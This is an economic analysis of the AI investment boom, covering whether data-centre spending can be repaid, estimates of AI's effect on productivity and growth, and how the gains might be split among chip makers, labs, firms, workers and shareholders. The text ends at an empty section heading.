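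*The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* (Hong, 2026) reports that Gartner expects $7.5 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2030, with annual spending approaching $2 trillion by the end. The required revenue is larger than the whole investment, so Gartner appears to expect data centres built in 2029 and 2030 to repay most of their cost by the end of 2030. Those data centres would still have years of use left, so the $4.9 trillion shortfall is not a forecast of losses.

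Spreading the cost over each asset's life gives a smaller gap. Suppose spending rises steadily along Gartner's path, owners want its 12% return, equipment starts earning the year after purchase, and the other assumptions match the earlier example. Owners would then need about $5.2 trillion by the end of 2030. That is $1.6 trillion more than Gartner expects them to receive, or roughly a third of the published gap. If chips last three years, the shortfall would be about $2.7 trillion, a little over half of the published gap.

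Gartner's revenue forecast may also be too low. It counts no more than 30% of customers' AI spending as infrastructure revenue, which implies about $12 trillion of total spending. If 43% reached the data-centre owners instead, the $1.6 trillion gap would close. Gartner also expects customers to spend only $66 billion on renting AI computing in 2027, according to *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (Gibson, 2026). Anthropic's computing bill was already running at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Gartner may classify some of that bill differently, but its forecast looks low.

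SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) predicted nearly $4 trillion of investment and just under $2 trillion of revenue by 2030, with revenue overtaking investment in 2032. Gartner's forecasts for both, published 11 months later, are almost twice as high, but Gartner also expects no adequate return before the end of 2032. The two forecasters use different definitions, but the comparison suggests that higher revenue forecasts have not brought the payoff closer because companies have also raised their spending.

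### Can revenue grow fast enough?

Revenue has kept up so far at two of the biggest builders. Google Cloud grew by 103% and Amazon Web Services (AWS) by 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to CFi.CN's *北美云厂商资本开支暴增 AI基建链迎来强催化* (2026). Applied to the previous year's revenue, those rates imply about $114 billion a year in additional sales across the two businesses. On the example's assumptions, Amazon and Alphabet need about $76 billion a year to repay their total 2025 investment, or $107 billion if chips last three years.

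The companies' 2026 investment, about $420 billion, would be harder to repay. Their two cloud businesses would have to grow by about 47% over the next year, and then by another 41% to repay the investment estimated for 2027. Their combined revenue grew by 59% over the past year, so growth could slow somewhat and still be enough. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. If the chips last only three years, however, the two businesses would have to grow by 66% and then 51%.

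This test is too strict in one respect, because some of the investment pays for warehouses, Google's search engine or replacing old machines, and does not need to bring in new cloud revenue. But it is also too lenient, because the revenue it counts includes money that AI labs raised from investors and then spent on computing.

The test is harder if we count only what the labs' own customers pay. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion at an annual pace. If both paid 58% of that to data-centre owners, as Anthropic does, the owners would receive about $63 billion a year. The requirement for 2028, excluding ordinary spending, is about $600 billion. The table shows when the labs' payments would reach that level, or half of it, at different growth rates.

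| Growth per quarter | Labs' users cover all $600bn | Labs' users cover half |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | Early 2028 | Late 2027 |
| 20% | Late 2029 | Late 2028 |
| 10% | Mid-to-late 2032 | Late 2030 |

The last column is probably more realistic, since Google and Meta also use AI in their advertising businesses and many other companies rent computing directly. Revenue at both labs grew by nearly half in the third quarter. At that rate, they would close the gap in time. But Anthropic's growth had already slowed sharply from the quarter before, and few businesses of this size have grown by half every three months for long.

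Growth of 20% a quarter would still double revenue every year, and would bring the labs to half the requirement by the end of 2028. At 10% a quarter, which would be exceptionally fast in most industries, they would reach half about two years later. Any data centres built after 2027 would raise the requirement further.

Cheaper computing could make the investment easier or harder to repay. Meta expects to make its AI product Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Fitzgerald quotes the company as saying this will make Muse profitable once its revenue grows. If Meta can charge the same price, each chip will earn far more, but if competition cuts prices tenfold, customers will have to use ten times as much computing work to keep revenue the same.

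Delay is expensive because chips lose value even while they sit idle. If the chips in the example were idle for the first of their five years, they would have to earn $157 billion in each of the other four, about 32% more than the $119.5 billion a year needed if they were used for all five. A year's delay would raise the annual earnings needed from the buildings by only about 12%, because their cost can be recovered over twenty years. Most of the losses from slow revenue growth would therefore fall on whoever paid for the chips.

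## How fast could the economy grow if AI succeeds?

In the long run, customers can keep spending more on AI only if it helps them produce more. Estimates of that gain vary enormously. At the low end, AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth. At the high end, the American economy grows by 15% a year at the start of 2030, compared with about 2% without AI.

Economists use two main methods to estimate how fast the economy could grow if AI succeeds. One adds up the savings on each kind of work that AI can do. The other calculates how productive AI would have to become to justify what companies are spending on it.

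### Adding up the tasks

The task-based method treats the economy as a list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or unloading a lorry. It relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in the cost of a task raises the whole economy's total factor productivity (TFP), or output for a given amount of labour and capital. The rise is roughly the percentage cost saving multiplied by the task's share of output. If contract review makes up 1% of the economy and AI cuts its cost by 30%, TFP rises by about 0.3%.

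The best-known estimate, from Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), is that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. About $20 of every $100 of American output comes from tasks that AI could affect, and Acemoglu estimated that using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of that, or $4.60. Labour accounts for 53.5% of the $4.60, or $2.46, and AI would save 27% of this labour cost, or 66 cents of the original $100. An earlier draft put the productivity gain at 0.71%, or 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. MIT Sloan reports that the effect on GDP would be closer to 1%.

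AI has improved a lot since 2024. According to the current version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), Acemoglu acknowledged in an October 2026 interview that agentic AI, which carries out long tasks by itself, had arrived faster than he expected, but maintained that businesses were still slow to adopt it. In June he had told Fortune (2026) that big gains from automation were possible but harder to get than people sometimes assume.

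Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) estimates a gain about ten times as large as Acemoglu's. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which has the newest estimates, describes three possible paths to 2030. The inputs below follow the comparison in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*.

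| Estimate | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those done with AI | Cost saving | Labour's share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| The same, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
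| The same, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

The tenfold gap between the first two rows comes from differences in three inputs, which multiply together. Aghion and Bunel assume three times as many exposed tasks, about twice as much profitable use and a 50% larger saving. Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so a 36% saving enters their formula as 0.45. Their substantial case is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

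The amount of use matters most in the extreme case, where AI does 30% of all the work in the economy by 2030, compared with less than 5% in Acemoglu's estimate. Korinek and colleagues put the share in mid-2026 at about 1.4%, so it would have to grow roughly ninefold in three and a half years to reach the substantial case and more than twentyfold to reach the extreme one. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic gains if people expect AI to be powerful, but the paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

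GDP rises by more than total factor productivity (TFP), because firms install more equipment as they become more productive. In the modest, substantial and extreme cases, GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% and 32.4% higher than it would have been without AI, and it grows by 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% over the year to 2030. In the substantial case, TFP accounts for about 3 of the 8.3 percentage points, and most of the rest comes from a capital stock that is 13.8% larger.

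*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, mainly by changing one input to Acemoglu's calculation. It projects from experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers that AI will raise productivity by 175% per task, and substitutes this for Acemoglu's 27% cost saving. But a worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64%, and no saving can exceed 100%. The paper also leaves out Acemoglu's allowance for tasks where using AI would not pay. Correcting both errors reduces the gain to roughly 2%, although better AI would also make more tasks worth automating, which would raise it.

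Most other estimates lie between the extremes. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Filippucci and colleagues expect 0.4 to 1.3 points of extra labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain, depending on how fast firms adopt AI, according to a summary by SUERF, a European finance forum. They expect 0.2 to 0.8 points in countries such as Italy and Japan, which have fewer of the industries that can use AI most. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London used trends in investment in software and other intangible assets to estimate up to 1 point a year for the United States and about 0.3 for Europe, according to MS2Discovery.

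These estimates have not risen consistently as AI has improved. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists two from 2023, when AI was far weaker. Goldman Sachs estimated 1.5 extra percentage points of growth a year, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated 2.8. The estimates seem to depend at least as much on economists' views about adoption as on the AI available at the time.

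The formula would also produce too low an estimate because it counts savings on existing work but omits anything that AI makes possible for the first time, which Acemoglu himself considers the more promising route. He gave Fortune the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news.

The formula also treats the saving as a single step, whereas machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost about the same, so the switch saves almost nothing at first, and the gain comes later as the machine improves. In the industries they studied, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. At that rate, a machine that only matches a worker's cost today will do the job for about a quarter less in ten years.

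### Working backwards from investment

Wachter and Wachter, who compiled the capital expenditure figures for the five big builders, argue that companies investing this much must expect AI to become much more productive, and that a simple model can show how large an increase they expect.

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector,

output = z^(1−α) × K^α

where K is the amount of capital, z is the sector's productivity and α is capital's share of income, which they set at one third. Doubling both z and K doubles output. Doubling K alone raises output by only 26%, so each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before.

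Firms in the AI sector keep adding capital until the last dollar earns 40 cents a year, which, as before, just covers the required return and the capital's loss of value. If z jumps, the last dollar earns more than that, so firms add capital until K has grown in the same proportion as z, which brings the last dollar's earnings back to 40 cents. The amount of capital firms want therefore shows how large a jump they believe in.

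Before the boom the five companies invested $155 billion a year. If that only replaced the quarter of their capital that wore out each year, they owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have invested $2,452 billion, counting the forecasts for the last two years. A jump in productivity of about 2.7 times explains that total:

- About $155 billion replaces the old capital that wears out in the first year.
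- About $1,050 billion expands the stock from $620 billion to $1,670 billion.
- About $1,250 billion replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years.

If the AI sector grows to 2.7 times its size and the rest of the economy stays the same, GDP rises by about 5%, because the sector made up about 3% of the economy before the jump.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for further breakthroughs, with a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. This produces three cases.

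| Case | Further jumps | Probability | AI's share of output | Rise in GDP once capital has adjusted | AI investment afterwards, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441bn |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186bn |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192bn |

The rise in GDP comes on top of ordinary growth, which would add about 19% over the same seven years. "Singularity" is only a label, since growth in the model stays finite.

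In the top case, GDP is 58 percentage points higher by 2030 according to the paper's abstract, but approximately 40 according to its introduction. The 58 points describe the economy after firms have built all the capital they want. In the model, firms close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want each year, and working through the equations on that basis gives a rise of about 39% in 2030. The introduction's figure is therefore the right one for that year, and the rest of the gain comes later.

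The moderate case is awkward for the builders because annual investment settles at $441 billion, about 60% below the estimate for 2027, even though AI works and every dollar of the original investment earns its required return. Once firms have finished expanding, they only need to replace what wears out.

In the model, there is a 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030. In the moderate case, this raises the average gain in GDP to about 30% by 2050, although the most likely single outcome is no further jump, with a 44% probability. In the singularity case, the average gain is 231%.

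If AI eventually becomes nearly the whole economy, growth averages about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter derived this figure from share prices in May 2026, which they calculated made sense only if dividends grew at about that rate. They chose the 4% probability to match. If shares were overpriced, the long-run growth forecast is too high.

### Interest rates and the return on shares

Faster growth should raise interest rates, because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. It should also raise the equity premium, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. In the model, AI shares pay off most when people are rich and need the money least, so investors hold them only if the average return is higher. The table uses a moderate assumption about how much investors dislike risk.

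| | Safe interest rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| Moderate | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| Transformative | 4.00% | 0.55% |
| Singularity | 4.18% | 1.00% |
| AI is the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

The paper's abstract reports increases of about half a percentage point in the safe rate and 3 points in the premium, but those figures are from the last row, which is a distant limit. In the moderate case, both changes are so small that investors might never notice them. Government borrowing costs could rise less than the safe rate does, or even fall, because faster growth makes a country's debt easier to repay and default less likely.

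### How much does the spending prove?

Only the first jump, a gain of about 5%, comes from investment data. The 20% and 58% figures depend on Wachter and Wachter's assumptions that each later jump has a 50% chance of happening and would match the first. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty.

Even the 5% holds only if managers are right about AI, because the method measures what companies believe. Companies have made large collective mistakes before, as with fibre-optic cable. The method also assumes that the last dollar of investment breaks even. Companies racing to build may each invest as if they will win the same customers, which makes the inferred jump too large. If half of the $1,050 billion expansion duplicates a rival's, the jump shrinks from 2.7 to about 1.8 and the gain in GDP to less than 3%.

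Wachter and Wachter also calculated a separate jump for each company, assuming that company expected to be the sole survivor. The results range from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each company's spending implies high hopes even on its own, but at most one of them can be the sole survivor.

Other errors would make the jump inferred from spending too small. Cautious managers invest too little, and a company with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high.

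The result also depends on capital's share of income. One third is normal for a whole economy, but data centres spend far more of their revenue on equipment and buildings than most businesses. If capital received 60% of the AI sector's income, the same investment would still imply a jump of 2.7, but the sector would start smaller and the gain in GDP would be about 3%.

Wachter and Wachter describe their moderate case as ten times the size of task-based estimates. That is fair for Acemoglu's figure, but the two methods have since produced closer estimates. A gain of 3–5% falls between the modest and substantial cases of Korinek and colleagues. The agreement is mildly reassuring because one method uses experiments and surveys of AI use, while the other uses company investment plans. Both still reflect expectations more than measured productivity.

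### When physical work holds back growth

Suppose that making a product takes ten hours, four of thinking and six of physical work. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the product takes 6.4 hours and the same workers can make 56% more. Even if AI cuts the thinking time to zero, the six hours of physical work limit the increase to 67%.

The bottleneck is looser when buyers can more easily switch to things that need more thinking and less physical work. Economists measure this ease of switching with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of zero, every product needs thinking and physical work in fixed proportions, as in the example. At 0.5, when thinking becomes 10% cheaper relative to physical work, buyers use about 5% more of it relative to physical work. At 1, they use about 10% more. The table shows total output as a multiple of its starting level, if workers can move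 freely between the two kinds of work.

| Speed of thinking work | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| 10 times | 1.56 | 1.89 | 2.51 |
| 100 times | 1.66 | 2.44 | 6.31 |
| Unlimited | 1.67 | 2.78 | Unlimited |

The simple task formula works well for small improvements because the elasticity hardly matters for them. For large improvements, the elasticity matters more than almost anything else. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, but published estimates range from below one to above one.

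A bottleneck limits how large the economy can become, but the economy can still grow very fast until it reaches that limit. At an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking makes the economy 2.8 times as large. That is growth of 2% a year if it takes fifty years, which would feel ordinary, or 11% a year if it takes ten. Growth would then slow unless machines also took over the physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030.

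Wachter and Wachter's model has no such bottleneck because it simply adds the output of the two sectors together, as if AI services kept their value however plentiful they became. If AI and physical work are poor substitutes, the price of AI services would fall as their supply grew, and AI would not reach 39% of the economy so easily. Wachter and Wachter accept that growth might reach a limit, but argue that their uncertainty about further jumps allows for this. The objection weakens the singularity case much more than the moderate case, where AI remains small.

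### If AI automates research

The case for much faster growth rests on a feedback loop: AI makes discoveries that lead to better and cheaper AI, which then makes further discoveries. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the theory.

The loop has to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. On the estimates Korinek and colleagues use, research effort has to rise about sevenfold each time the stock of ideas doubles to keep ideas growing at the same rate. That much effort is hard to supply when people do the research. If AI does it, better ideas could increase the effort by making chips cheaper and models more efficient, and by making the economy rich enough to buy more of both.

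Whether growth explodes depends on how much research increases as ideas accumulate. If each doubling of ideas brings only four times as much research, the growth rate of ideas falls by nearly half each time and the feedback loop fades. If it brings sixteen times as much, the growth rate more than doubles each time. Starting from growth of 2% a year, the first doubling of ideas would then take 24 years, the second 11 and the third 5. In the equations, growth becomes infinite after 44 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. In reality, a shortage of energy, materials or something else would slow it first.

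Research has bottlenecks too, since people still have to run clinical trials and build prototypes. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, which they consider a lower bound. Their model ties research spending to GDP and leaves out the effect of new ideas on AI itself, so it cannot produce a self-reinforcing explosion. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* attributes the extreme scenario to self-improving AI and faster adoption, but the model takes those improvements as given. The scenario's 15% growth is therefore an estimate of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and little evidence of whether automated research will produce such AI.

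But bottlenecks may not be decisive. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model from the same year in which growth can still explode if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough. The dispute is therefore partly about whether machines take over the slow parts of research before those parts stop the loop.

Explosive growth would raise interest rates far more than the half point in Wachter and Wachter's abstract. In slides on the Bank of England's website, Korinek describes an economy in which machines build more machines, and the interest rate equals the rate at which they produce new ones minus the rate at which they wear out. If $100 of machines made $30 of new ones a year while $10 wore out, their owner would earn 20%, and few people would lend for much less.

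## Who would capture the gains if AI transforms the economy?

A 20% return on machines would attract investment until machines were plentiful and the return fell. Unusually large profits mostly end this way. Part of the gains from a new technology goes to the owners of whatever stays scarce, and competition passes the rest to users.

An asset is scarce if buyers can't easily do without it and nobody can quickly make more of it. *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a paper from America's National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that for most of history that asset was land. Land limited the size of the population, so it was valuable and labour was cheap. After the Industrial Revolution, machines became easy to multiply but workers remained scarce, so wages rose. Living standards in advanced economies are now about twenty times as high as they were before it. AI could make workers' skills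 easy to multiply too.

Scarcity can also be temporary when companies can make more of what is scarce. They can build more chip factories, though they can't make more land or minerals. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) expect computing to earn very high returns at first. Once companies have built enough of it, which may take a long time, it would earn the same return as any other capital.

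### Who has something scarce?

**Chip makers.** Nvidia can keep its large profits as long as customers cannot get equivalent chips elsewhere. Google's own chips, which Broadcom supplies, are one of the main threats to those profits. According to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. But buyers have little bargaining power while chips remain scarce. If chip designs became interchangeable while TSMC's factories stayed full, much of Nvidia's profit would move to TSMC, which makes both Nvidia's and Google's chips.

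**Memory and power suppliers.** Memory makers' large profits last only as long as the shortage, because their products are fairly similar and prices can fall steeply afterwards. A power company with the only spare grid connection in an area can charge a lot, because a data centre's owner would rather pay double for electricity than leave the building idle. A one-gigawatt data centre costs tens of billions of dollars to build but only $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The power company loses this advantage if a regulator sets the price or the owner can install generators on site.

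**Data-centre operators.** An hour on a given Nvidia chip is much the same whoever owns it. Operators therefore earn large profits only if they have sites and grid connections that rivals cannot get, or if customers find it expensive to move their data to another cloud. Otherwise, new construction pushes the price of renting chips down towards the cost of providing them.

**Firms that use AI.** A law firm that adopts AI before its rivals can keep the savings. Once its rivals buy the same tool, clients can insist on lower fees. Firms keep more of the gain if they own something AI cannot reproduce, such as a patent or a trusted name.

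**Consumers.** Households gain most when every earlier stage of the supply chain is competitive. Even then, some of the gain may go to owners of things in fixed supply. If AI saves every household in a city $2,000 a year and they all use the money to bid for the same homes, landlords end up with much of it.

**Model labs.** A lab earns large profits if its model is much better than the alternatives or if its customers cannot easily leave.

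### Dividing $100

Suppose a law firm pays $120 to have a batch of contracts reviewed, and AI can do the same work with $20 of computing. The $20 covers electricity and a normal return for the owners of the chips and buildings. AI therefore creates $100 of value.

If only one lab has a good enough model, it can charge up to $120. It doesn't know exactly how much each customer would pay, so it settles on $90. The lab keeps $70 and the law firm saves $30.

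Now suppose several rivals have models almost as good. Their models also cost $20 to run, but the law firm has to spend $10 correcting the results. The rivals undercut one another until they charge $20, which makes the law firm's total cost $30. The leading lab can therefore charge no more than $30. It keeps $10, which is what its lead is worth to the customer, and the law firm saves $90.

Finally, suppose the labs are just as competitive but computing is in short supply, and other customers would pay $80 for the computing this job needs. The rivals now have to charge $80, and the leader can charge $90.

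| Who gets the $100 | One dominant lab | Near-equal rivals | Near-equal rivals, scarce computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | $70 | $10 | $10 |
| Owners of computing, above a normal return | $0 | $0 | $60 |
| Law firm | $30 | $90 | $30 |

The law firm pays $90 in both the first and last cases, so a high price for AI does not show that labs are making the money. If law firms also compete hard with one another, most of their savings go to clients.

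The $10 also has to pay for developing the model. Suppose development costs $6 billion, and the lab's lead brings in $1.5 billion a month across all customers. The lab breaks even if it stays ahead for four months. If rivals catch up after three, it loses $1.5 billion.

### How long does a lead last?

Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained numbers, or weights, so that anyone can download and run the models.

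*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first achieved the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship models were 71 to 130 days behind when they came out, so the lag has been short for years but has not disappeared.

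Open models are also cheaper. In September the best of them scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months is close to Epoch's. Users of open models still have to pay for computing, so these models threaten the labs' profits much more than the chip makers'.

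The price of any given AI capability is falling very fast. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, calculated the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. It fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

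Some of the fall in prices may come from labs selling below cost, but this cannot explain much of it. OpenAI would have had to roughly double its prices in the third quarter to cover its costs, even if it had kept every customer. By comparison, a 13-fold annual fall compounds to more than 2,000-fold over three years.

Falling prices alone do not show that labs are losing profit. If computing for the contract review fell from $20 to $2, the leading lab's price would fall from $30 to $12, but its profit would stay at $10. The timing of the price falls is better evidence. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a new capability falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that labs may briefly charge a premium before competition removes it.

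Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat to the leading labs than they seem, because the labs are also cutting the cost of older capabilities. That may help the labs keep their customers, but at lower prices.

There is less evidence on whether customers switch. Anthropic's accounts show that its customers have mostly stayed and spent more. But a business can move half its work to another lab and remain a customer, and rapid growth elsewhere in the business would hide the loss. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found in August 2026 that open models could do many of the same coding tasks as closed ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive work, though the newsletter's writer still pays for the most capable closed model.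 Customers may therefore split their spending, paying a premium only for the hardest tasks. The labs' profits would then depend on how much work needs the best model.

### Why a few labs might still win

Developing a leading model has become very expensive. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, and in the third quarter of 2026 it spent that much about every four days. A lab that spreads $10 billion of research over 10 billion tasks has to recover $1 on each. A rival that spends the same on research but has a tenth of the customers has to recover $10 on each, which would use up the leader's entire margin in the contract example. Interconnects counts only four substantial suppliers of closed models. Those suppliers also get feedback from users to train on, which the makers of downloadable models mostly lack.

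A lead could also grow if AI takes over AI research. Suppose one lab is four months ahead of a rival that progresses at the same speed. If the leader then doubles its speed and the rival does not, after a year the gap is 16 months of progress at the old speed. Open models would no longer be close substitutes, and the division of the $100 would move back towards the first column. In October, Epoch AI answered "Not yet" when asked whether AI can automate AI research. Rivals could also use AI to speed up their research, unless the leader had tools that nobody else could buy.

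That is one reason for a lab to keep its best model to itself. Raschka notes that labs may reach a given score privately before they release a model that matches it, so the public lag may understate their lead. A lab could also use a private model to run its own law firm or design its own drugs. Rivals would find it harder to learn from the model, but the lab would not necessarily earn more. If other law firms can use public models that are nearly as good, the lab's firm still has an advantage of only $10 per job. The lab would also give up the income from selling access.

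The evidence so far suggests that labs will keep competing and that suppliers of computing will earn large rents while shortages last. Automated research could change that quickly, and the short lag between leading labs and their rivals in the past is weak evidence that it won't.

### How much have innovators kept before?

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Innovators initially captured about 7% of the value, but these profits faded by about 20% a year as others copied their innovations.

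If AI raised American GDP by 5%, the gain that Wachter and Wachter infer from the first wave of investment, it would add about $1.6 trillion a year. At Nordhaus's rate, innovators would keep about $35 billion of that, far less than Nvidia's operating profit alone, which is running at $310 billion a year.

The comparison is rough because Nvidia sells to the whole world, its customers are paying for gains they expect later, and some of its profit is an ordinary return on its investment. Still, Nvidia's profits would be hard to reconcile with Nordhaus's average for long unless AI produced far more value. They are easier to explain as rent from a shortage.

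AI might still break the historical pattern. Many inventions are ideas that rivals can copy cheaply, but every use of AI needs scarce equipment, and the equipment's owner can charge each time. However, a lab's lead in any one capability fades much faster than 20% a year, so the lab has to keep developing new capabilities.

Nordhaus's 2.2% figure covers only profits above a normal return on capital, so data-centre owners could recover more than 2.2% of the value they help to create. If customers paid $600 billion for computing and gained $1.6 trillion from using it, the owners could earn a normal return while users kept $1 trillion.

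### When do wages rise?

Most people earn more from work than from shares, so cheap AI services may not make them better off if their wages fall. In Korinek and Suh's model, work is a collection of small tasks. Machines can do the simpler ones, only people can do the rest, and every product requires both kinds.

Automation at first raises wages because machines take over some tasks and workers move to the others, which become the bottleneck. But as automation spreads, workers crowd into fewer tasks. Eventually they are no longer scarce, and they earn no more than it would cost to replace them with machines.

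The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to an invented economy. One "machine" is enough equipment to do an automated task as fast as one person. A wage of 1 is what a worker earns once people and machines are interchangeable.

| Tasks machines can do | Machines per worker | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 92% |
| 60% | 5 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 69% |
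| 80% | 5 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 90% | 5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 17% |
| 90% | 20 | 19.8 | 3.9 | 20% |

With five machines per worker, wages rise until machines can do about 60% of tasks and then fall by two-thirds. In the last row, automation is just as advanced but there are four times as many machines. The few tasks left to people are a bottleneck again, and wages are above their earlier peak. Wages therefore depend on whether investment, which gives workers more machines to work with, keeps up with automation, which makes workers easier to replace. Because the machines remain after a building boom, workers can benefit from it even if it ruins the investors.

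Once machines can do everything, however, extra machines no longer raise wages. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy that reaches this point in 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse, although growth reaches 18% a year. With the paper's starting values, wages end up about 64% below their initial level. In another simulation, AI quickly automates many tasks but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then start to recover after about nine years as investment catches up.

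Shortages of natural resources make the outlook for wages worse because they limit how many machines companies can build. In a simulation where the owners of such resources receive a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years even though automation is no faster than in the past.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies a distant future in which AI can do all valuable work and computing is abundant. Nobody would pay a worker more than the cost of the computing needed to replace them. If replacing a lawyer takes $520 of computing an hour, this limit hardly matters. But if that cost falls 13-fold a year, the limit drops to $40 an hour after one year and about $3 after two. The cost of using AI will probably fall more slowly for whole jobs than for test questions, since jobs involve checking, physical work and dealing with people. Restrepo also assumes that the amount of computing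 needed to replace a person eventually stops falling, which leaves a floor under wages.

Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before AGI, in contrast to the collapse Korinek and Suh describe. One difference is that in Korinek and Suh's model a machine matches a worker equally well at every automated task, while Restrepo lets people specialise in the work that would take the most computing to replace. But in his model workers' share of income still falls towards zero, because computing keeps growing and the number of people does not.

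That limit may be some way off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10^21 operations a second, and that one human brain performs 10^15 to 10^18. On those figures, the brains of eight billion people have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computing power of the world's computers. If computers' total power grew 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates AI computing capacity recently did, it would match that of human brains in roughly 9 to 17 years. The figure for computers comes from 2023, so the gap is already smaller.

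Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. If output grows tenfold and workers' share drops from 60% to 12%, wages double, but if the share drops to 3%, they halve. Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages could rise or fall under full automation, depending partly on how important natural resources are and which kinds of technology improve.

### Who owns the shares, and where?

If profits grow at the expense of wages, households benefit according to what they own. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households hold close to 90% of the shares that households own directly or through mutual funds. If AI added an average of $1,000 per household to profits and companies paid it all out, households in the top tenth would get an average of about $9,000 each and the others about $110. The true split would be somewhat more even, because many people also own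 shares through pension plans.

Employees of AI companies can gain a lot through wages and shares, but these companies employ few people relative to their sales. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated annual revenue per employee at about $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI, more than at any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000.

Anyone with an internet connection can benefit from cheap AI, but the largest profits go to companies in the United States, Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments are best placed to tax them. A country that imports its AI could lose jobs and tax revenue while the profits go abroad. Its residents can still buy shares in the foreign companies, but that does little for people without savings.

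Open models could let other countries keep more of the value. *Investment Ahead of Revenue* (Goswami, 2026) recommends that India adapt these models instead of developing leading ones of its own, since open models perform nearly as well at a fraction of the training cost. India would avoid paying the labs' profit margins, but it would still pay Nvidia's because it would need to import chips.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

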